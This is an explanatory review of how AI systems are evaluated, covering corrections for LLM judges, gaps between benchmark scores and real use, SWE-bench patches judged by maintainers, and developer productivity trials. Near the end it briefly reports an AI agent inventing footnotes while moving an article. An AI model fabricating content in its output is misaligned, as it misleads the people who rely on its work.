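*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within limits set by the human labels. If staff found 40 bad replies and the judge rejected 24 of them, the method would restrict its estimate of the judge's true rejection rate for bad replies to between roughly 51% and 68%.

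These limits stop a small sample from producing implausible error rates. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, they reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, as much as roughly 10% more labels would. A version that first grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues' method can go beyond the limit proved by Dorner and colleagues because their theorem covers only unbiased methods, while this one accepts a small bias in exchange for less noise. If the limits it sets on the judge's error rates are wrong, though, more data may not remove the bias. When failures are rare, wrong limits on how often the judge rejects good outputs do the most harm. The method also uses the same labels to set the limits and to estimate the score, which Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover.

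### When the judge errs differently on different models

Every method so far can fail if the shop labels one bot's replies and applies the correction to another's. Suppose a rival bot is also right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge rejects only 30% of them. The judge gives the rival 90%. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on the first bot gives 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected score. Self-preference could have the same effect if the rival ran on the same model as the judge.

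Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference with two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
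| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Without correction, both judges put the wrong model ahead. Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates made that false lead about 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and the 95% intervals still excluded zero. With separate error rates, the intervals ran from about −64 points to +35 or more, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

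Youden's J, defined as p + q − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good outputs from bad. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, which was a warning sign. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval.

Sharing error rates can produce a false gap even when two models pass this check. On the maths questions, the two models were almost equal and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but sharing error rates still produced false gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. The shop should therefore label a random sample of each bot's replies, even though this doubles the work.

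### What an evaluation should report

Readers can't check any of these assumptions if a leaderboard gives only a score and the judge's name. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose 45 questions, arranged on five cards, for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The table covers some of these questions, with invented answers for the shop.

| Card | What it asks for | What the shop might write |
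|---|---|---|
| Context | The use, the people affected and the source of the items | Real refund questions; a wrong deadline can cost a customer the refund |
| Evaluation criteria | What counts as good, who decided, and what the criteria miss | Support staff wrote four items, which don't cover invented addresses |
| Prototyping | The judges and prompts tried, hard cases and when testing stopped | Three prompts on 60 separate replies, including questions about two orders |
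| Pipeline | The exact model version, date, settings, full prompt and scoring rule | The full prompt, with the refund policy included; a reply must pass every item |
| Evaluation | How the team checked the judge, detailed results and possible harm | Staff graded 200 random replies; results listed separately for late deliveries |

The cards are based on a review of earlier research, mainly on summarisation, safety training and data labelling, not on a trial showing that they improve evaluations. They also leave the choice of statistics open. Fiedler's checklist is more specific and covers whether and how the score is corrected, whether models share the human labels, what the confidence interval covers, and the judge's error rates. If two models answered the same questions, the interval should account for that pairing.

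The shop could report the statistical part in a few sentences: "Staff passed 164 of 200 randomly chosen replies. The judge passed 157 of those 164 and rejected 19 of the other 36. It passed 84% of another 10,000 replies. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives a corrected score of 80%, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points for sampling error."

Chehbouni and colleagues stress that validity depends on how a team interprets the scores in a particular setting, so evidence from one task doesn't automatically carry over to another. The shop therefore can't just cite earlier research as having validated the judge. Its 200 labels support a claim about this bot's answers to refund questions. If the shop starts using the bot for warranty claims, its staff will need to grade a new sample.

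## How the gap between benchmark score and real use is measured

Even a perfectly corrected judge score describes only the benchmark's tasks. The gap between the benchmark and real use is the difference between a tool's benchmark result and the released tool's result on the same measure when people use it.

Subtracting a measure of real use from a benchmark score makes sense only if both are in the same unit. An 84% benchmark score for a shop's support bot, for example, can't be compared this way with a two-minute cut in the time staff spend on each refund. Even two percentages can measure different things. If 84% of the bot's benchmark replies pass, and 70% of customers who ask it about the refund deadline request a refund in time, the 14-point difference doesn't measure the bot's errors, because some of the other customers may have decided to keep their purchase. For a proper comparison,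 staff could grade a random sample of live replies by the benchmark's rules.

### Level, ranking and rate of improvement

The table shows the share of good replies for two invented bots, graded in the same way on a benchmark and in real use.

| Bot | Benchmark, start of year | Real use, start of year | Benchmark, end of year | Real use, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
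| B | 60% | 45% | 80% | 55% |

At the end of the year, bot A's level differs by 30 points between the benchmark and real use. The ranking is the same, because A leads B in both settings. The rate of improvement differs, because each bot gained 20 points on the benchmark and only 10 in use. A shop needs an accurate ranking to choose between the bots, and an accurate level to decide whether a bot can work unsupervised.

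Rankings can be compared even when scores are in different units. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term predictive validity for the correlation between systems' ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on new tasks. It cites a contest in which 149 teams' AI agents worked on industrial maintenance problems. Among 20 teams in the planning track, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69, so the order was partly preserved even though scores fell by 11.3 points on average. In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Neither figure shows how the agents would perform in a factory, because the hidden tasks were still a test.

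In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their reliability score averages measures of consistency, robustness and predictability, so a point of reliability is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. One component, the consistency of outcomes on a task, is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on this measure. Some of the slow progress could therefore come from how they defined reliability.

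### Four designs

Each study design tests some of the four assumptions behind treating a judge's score as evidence that a tool is useful: the judge's ratings agree with experts' ratings, experts' ratings reflect what users need, the test tasks resemble real ones, and the system tested is the one people use.

| Design | What it isolates | What it can confuse | Premises it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
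| Regrade the same outputs by the standard of the people who would use them | The grading standard | A different standard with strict or inconsistent graders | The judge tracks experts; experts track users' needs, if users do the regrading |
| Give systems an organisation's own tasks | The choice of tasks, if the grading stays the same | Different tasks with leaked benchmark answers or a different set-up | Test tasks resemble real ones |
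| Run a randomised trial with and without the tool | The effect of offering people the tool | The model with its interface, training and amount of use | All four together |
| Correlate benchmark scores with live outcomes across systems | Whether higher scores go with better outcomes | The score with everything else that differs between systems | All four together, mainly for ranking |

Regrading changes only the standard and keeps the tasks and outputs fixed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used this design to compare automated tests of code with the decisions of software maintainers. The new graders should also grade some past outputs known to be good, without being told which ones they are. For example, if a shop's staff reject a fifth of the past replies that led to successful refunds, part of any gap between the benchmark score and their grades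 comes from their strictness.

An organisation can check whether a public score carries over to its work by testing the model on its own tasks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry based their safety decisions on internal testing, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. A model may score lower on private tasks for several reasons, for example because the tasks are harder or because it saw the public benchmark's answers in training. If the organisation also writes a new rubric, it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tasks and how much from the new grading standard.

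A randomised trial measures what happens to people. The shop could offer the bot to half its customers at random and compare how many in each group request refunds in time. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define a tool's utility as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

utility = ability after using the tool − ability before

The baseline can also be what people can do without the tool at the same point in time. A randomised control group provides that comparison. In a simple before-and-after study, researchers could mistake the effects of ordinary learning or a quieter month for a benefit of the tool. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, because a benchmark usually covers only the AI. If a trial finds no benefit, any of the four premises may be false, or people may have ignored the tool.

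The fourth design needs many systems with both a benchmark score and a live result. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report, describes an unusually direct example. The developers tested 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits. In each live experiment, they randomly assigned some users to the new version and compared them with users of the existing product. They then correlated the changes in live results with scores on five offline benchmarks.

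One benchmark replays recorded editing sessions and uses a judge to assess suggestions that match no labelled example. In the project's two phases, its total score had rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 with the number of suggestions users accepted, and 0.84 and 0.60 with the number they dismissed. None of the reported correlations was statistically significant after adjustment for the number tested. Models that made more suggestions may have scored higher whether or not users wanted the suggestions.

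The benchmarks could still be useful despite these results. Each correlation used at most ten experiments, and with ten systems a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, even without adjustment. The developers had also screened models offline before testing them live, and they left out four versions whose live experiments they had stopped early, mostly because of clear regressions. This removed some of the bad versions that a benchmark could most easily have caught.

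The same project shows how the premise about the system can fail. A new model scored 82.3% on multi-line code completion, and its predecessor scored 75.9%. When the new model went live without changes to the editor, the amount of suggested code that users accepted and kept for 30 seconds fell by 13%. The offline test had compared the new model with the predecessor alone, but users had been using the predecessor together with a separate completion model.

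### Where the gap comes from

Different tasks or conditions can reverse a result. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote one layer of an image-recognition model to run faster. The new code was much faster when tested alone, but it slowed down the full model. In the isolated test, the layer had to fetch its inputs from slow memory. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were already in fast memory, which left less room to speed up the original code.

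The standard for a good answer can also differ between a benchmark and real use. A benchmark that checks only the date would pass the rival bot's answer, "5 April", but a customer who doesn't know how to request a refund also needs instructions.

Performance in use also depends on how people interact with the tool. In one of the Copilot experiments, both groups had the same model, but for one group the editor stopped repeating suggestions that the user had ignored. In that group, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in accepted ones. A benchmark of the model alone would have given both versions the same score.

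Pass rates also count every error equally. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) contrasts deleting a company's live database with misspelling a command. Suppose one bot gets 100 of 1,000 replies wrong, and each error costs the shop £1 in staff time. A second bot makes only 50 errors, but ten of them are mistaken refunds of £60 and the other 40 cost £1 each. The second bot has the better score, but its errors cost £640, compared with £100 for the first. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

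The fifth source is unreliability across repeated tries. Suppose the bot needs ten steps to process a refund and gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently, it completes about 35% of refunds (0.9¹⁰). To complete 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

The result depends heavily on whether the steps fail independently. The bot completes 90% of refunds if all the errors fall on the same tenth of them, but none if each step fails on a different tenth. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore advises against multiplying the reliabilities of components in multi-agent systems without evidence that the components fail independently. An agent that notices and corrects its errors would also do better than the simple calculation predicts.

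### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how far scores fall when a model has to be right every time. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get 16 in a row right, four for each variant in a group.

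| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | All 16 answers in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of groups.

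If every answer from Gemini 4 Carbon had been independent, it would have got all 16 right in only about 49% of groups (0.956¹⁶). It actually did so in 80.5%, because a model that answers a question correctly once usually does so again. Answers to the four variants were much closer to independent. Raising Carbon's 93.8% to the fourth power gives 77.4%, close to the actual result. Repeating the same question therefore lowers the score only a little, while the losses from small changes to the question compound almost as they do in the ten-step example.

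Across the models, about half of the drop came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, rather than from inconsistent answers to the same question. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the drop did, since requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

The benchmark can't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to a text-only support bot. People answered only one question from each group, so nobody tested whether they would be consistent across all the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models, even though the researchers had dropped questions that more than one of four people missed.

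A single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. A second model reviewed those marked wrong and considered about 3% of them possibly correct or defensible. Because it reviewed only those answers, it could not find wrong answers that the judge had passed.

### A collection of failures

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the gap is systematic across education, healthcare, software and law. The paper gives its number of cases as 28 in the abstract and main table, 24 in the table's caption and 25 in the text. It identifies three recurring problems: a convenient measure replaces the real goal, short-term results stand in for lasting ability, and averages hide harm to particular groups. In one case, an algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score.

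The cases show that these problems can occur in many fields, but not how common they are, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases in which good scores didn't translate into real usefulness. Twenty-eight failures would be alarming among 40 deployments but not among 10,000. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to choose deployments without knowing how they turned out, for example by following every AI tool that a group of hospitals bought in one year.

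The collection is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Several cases don't involve generative AI, including a sepsis alert, a criminal risk score and heart monitor alarms. Others describe a concern instead of a measured failure, such as the possibility that AI summaries harm students' long-term memory. The account of the sepsis alert is also inconsistent. It missed 67% of cases according to the text, but outside testing found "high or reasonable" performance according to the table.

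Mondal and Bhardwaj still consider benchmarks valuable for quick development and low-stakes tracking. They argue that when errors have serious consequences, a good score is necessary but not sufficient.

### Whether benchmarks still rank systems correctly

Most of the 28 cases concern a single kind of system, so they can't show whether benchmarks rank competing systems correctly. Defenders of benchmarks argue that the ranking is often right even when the scores don't match performance in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this case for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. ImageNet scores don't reliably predict scores on other collections of images, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on those collections.

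*SHELF* (2026) found similar agreement for embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search and classification. It ranked 24 models by how well they identified a text's subject, and the ranking on its synthetic test resembled those on two natural collections. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, the rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.78.

The results of *Humanity's First Exam* also support the defenders. Requiring 16 correct answers lowered scores by 5 to 50 points but hardly changed the order of the 18 models. Apart from one tie, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places.

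Other rankings transfer badly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests might predict, though many of the models were old and small. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared model rankings across different sets of questions about the same use. Some rankings were nearly the same, while others were partly reversed. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) proposes a partial remedy by giving more weight to the questions that best reproduce people's ranking of the models.

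All of these studies compare one set of test results or preferences with another. The Copilot experiments used live outcomes, but they were too few to settle the question.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) helps explain when a ranking should hold, using a simple model in which a score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Bias, like judge error, can reverse the order only if it favours some systems over others. Questions that every leading model answers correctly no longer help rank those models, so noise and bias matter more.

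Rankings are more trustworthy for systems whose scores are far apart than for the leading models a buyer is likely to compare. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the top five models were within 2.2 points of each other when scored on a single answer, with margins of error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points. When all 16 answers had to be right, their scores spread over 12 points, but the margins of error also grew, to between 4 and 6 points.

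## Coding benchmarks compared with code review and developer time

On the best-known coding benchmarks, a program grades the answers, so a language model judge can't be the reason a high score fails to carry over to real use. Coding also leaves a public record of what people do with the answers. Many open-source projects work publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, the developers who look after it, decide whether to merge the change.

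### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue (a written bug report or request) that a person fixed in code the maintainers then merged. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests used to grade it.

As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the benchmark then runs two groups of tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. "Fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check that the bug is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests, which passed both before and after the fix, check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes both groups.

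SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that people screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. It covers a narrow kind of work. The screeners estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. The tasks all come from twelve public Python projects, which models have probably seen in training, and nearly half come from one of these, the web framework Django.

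### Whether maintainers would merge the patches that pass

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the regrading design in its March 2026 study. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

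The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rated about 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths ready, so they probably rejected many over finishing touches that reviewers disagree about. METR therefore treated 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34 / 68, or 50% of the human baseline. All the human patches pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

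METR reports the two gaps in the table. The average scores follow from those gaps and the 68% baseline.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 |
| Relative to the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24.2 |

According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. On these averages, the rejected share is about 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

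The adjusted gap depends heavily on those 47 human patches. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since the code was already in their projects. That would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

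METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A small check supports this assumption, since maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are errors that the tests missed, but the tests were never meant to measure code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

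All three projects had a gap, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The evidence that it is growing is weak. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate has a standard error of 5.5 and is based on five models. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five that was not state of the art when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

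METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers were at a disadvantage too, because they could not run the project's usual automatic checks.

The models are also old; the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes fast. METR estimated that Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 50 minutes when success means passing the tests, but only on 8-minute tasks when it means maintainers' approval. At Becker's pace, 8 minutes would become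 50 in about 8 to 16 months. Test scores would also keep rising during that time, so the test-based estimate could still be higher than the one based on maintainers' approval.

### Strict tests and weak tests

Tests can reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. Suppose a shop's refund software counts 30 days from purchase, and the issue is a request to count from delivery instead. If a test requires the exact message "Refund period over", which isn't in the issue, it will reject correct patches that word the message differently. If the only test uses an order that arrived five days after purchase, it will accept a patch that adds five days to every deadline.

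A model's score is therefore too low where tests are too strict and too high where they are too weak. These errors could cancel out by chance in a benchmark's average and still leave models ranked wrongly, because a model that happens to guess the message a strict test expects gains on one that doesn't.

OpenAI found both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It had recommended Pro after concluding that flawed tasks and leaked answers had made SWE-bench Verified uninformative. On Pro's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed:

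1. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers found tests that were too strict or too weak, instructions that omitted something the tests required, and instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour.

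The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers judged these to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The true figure may be higher, because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, and a weak test can accept a wrong solution without leaving a suspicious failure to investigate.

A model can still pass a broken task. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

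Stronger tests give one estimate of how many wrong patches pass a benchmark. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, describe SWE-ABS, which generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified from the official fixes. By their count, these tests reject 18.6% of the 14,446 previously passing patches from 39 agents.

But tests based on one particular fix can also be too strict. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and judged eight of them correct. Seven had failed over a detail that wasn't specified in the issue, such as a function's name, and the eighth had failed a faulty test.

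### AI models as code reviewers

Many teams now have a second model review each patch before merging it, which could catch errors that tests miss. Shen and colleagues tested this on 90 Django patches that had all passed the original tests. When they rechecked the patches, they counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but they couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches.

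Raising the reviewer's effort from low to high reduced the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67% to 45% for Opus, from 65% to 49% for Sonnet and from 78% to 51% for Haiku. Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. The stronger tests reject about 17% of passing Django patches. If those are all wrong, a reviewer with these average error rates would raise the share of correct patches from 83% before review to 89% among the patches it accepted.

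Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, 32 may be defensible because the issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. Without those 32, the study no longer supports the claim that high effort catches more. The labels came from tests and the researchers' own review, not from Django's maintainers. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds a review tool of this kind.

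A judge is stricter when it can see a good solution. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) studied conflicts that arise when two developers change the same code in incompatible ways. A judge compared a model's resolution with the one the developers had chosen, and the study checked 292 of the judge's verdicts against human labels. People agreed with every resolution that the judge accepted, but it accepted only 64.6% of the ones that people considered good. It also accepted four of the five resolutions that failed a program's check of the code's structure, so a program should do that check.

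Agreement is weaker when judges assess code quality. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) used 18 judges, each of which counted one kind of problem in a patch. Across 100 patches, their counts correlated with those of two experienced Java developers at 0.395 to 0.684. The developers were researchers who did not maintain the code, so they may not have known the conventions that METR's maintainers cared about.

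Live projects offer only a poor comparison with real merge decisions. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests when only an AI reviewer had commented, and 68.4% when only people had. The difference may mean that the AI's comments were less useful, but maintainers may also not have commented on pull requests they didn't intend to merge.

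### How often live projects accept agents' patches

Acceptance rates in live projects look much higher than METR's. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that projects accepted 85.8% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 55.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent, and 82.6% of those from people.

A merge often involves no independent review, though. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents to projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of likes. Only 39.7% received a comment or review from anyone other than the account that opened them, and 24.2% received a formal review. Codex also opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, while Devin uses its own bot account. A Codex user can throw away bad patches before anyone else sees them, which may explain part of Codex's lead.

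Acceptance also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make code faster. Projects merged or rejected some of the fixes by GitHub's Copilot without any written comment. Of these, the merged fixes came from projects with a typical merge rate of 77%, and the rejected ones from projects with a typical rate of 45%. Description length and change size were the same in both groups.

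A fairer comparison keeps the developers and projects the same. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that did this and found that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers had written without it. The tasks may still have differed.

A merged pull request can also have needed human help, which METR's design ruled out. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) is based on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests. In 15.4% of the merged ones, a reviewer had to ask for changes or change the code directly.

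Reversals after the merge are a better sign of quality than acceptance. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), developers later reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. This suggests that lax review doesn't fully explain Codex's high acceptance rate, although developers may have given Codex easier work. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are now well out of date.

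### Trials of developers' speed

Checking an agent's patch before merging it may take a developer longer than writing the code would have. Randomised trials can measure this. In the best-known one, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. When allowed AI, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

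Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

According to METR, leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown applies to experts who know the code well and have high standards for what they merge. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

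METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

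METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

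An independent reanalysis supports this. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were holding back this kind of task.

METR has since tried a design in which everyone does the same task with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working alone.

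Surveys give larger estimates of the speedup. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. The two can differ because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an unnecessary interactive chart. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

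### From faster coding to released software

Even a real gain in coding speed can lead to a smaller gain in finished work, because changes also have to be reviewed and tested. Suppose the shop's developers spend two hours writing each change to its website and two hours reviewing and testing it. An agent that halves the writing time cuts the total from four hours to three, so the team can finish a third more changes, not twice as many. If the agent's code takes an extra hour to review, the total is back to four hours.

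*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with a 180% rise in commits (saved sets of code changes) and a 50% rise in the number of projects developers worked on, but only a 30% rise in releases of finished software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew in most, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

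*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern inside about 700 companies, using differences in when they adopted AI tools. After companies adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests, but the number of completed work items did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions, so review seems to have become the bottleneck.

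Neither study is a randomised trial. Developers who adopt a new tool may be about to start a busy project anyway, although both teams checked for signs of this. It is also unclear from the studies how much users benefited, because a release could be a major new product or a small correction.

The choice of measure can therefore decide whether AI appears to help a little or a lot. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one answer for every setting.

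## Professional work and health advice compared with benchmark scores

Automated tests can check a software patch, but not whether a chart is clear or a business plan is sound. Benchmarks of professional work therefore depend on human graders or a language model judge. When their scores mislead, the cause may be the grader, the choice of tasks, or how people use the answers.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

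Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work, beginning with one researcher's job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) covers three tasks: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from survey results, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The researcher counted a task as done only if he would use the result himself, and the AI agents failed all three.

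The rebuilt website worked, but many of its predictions differed widely from the real model's. After about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The agent that moved the finished article invented the footnotes.

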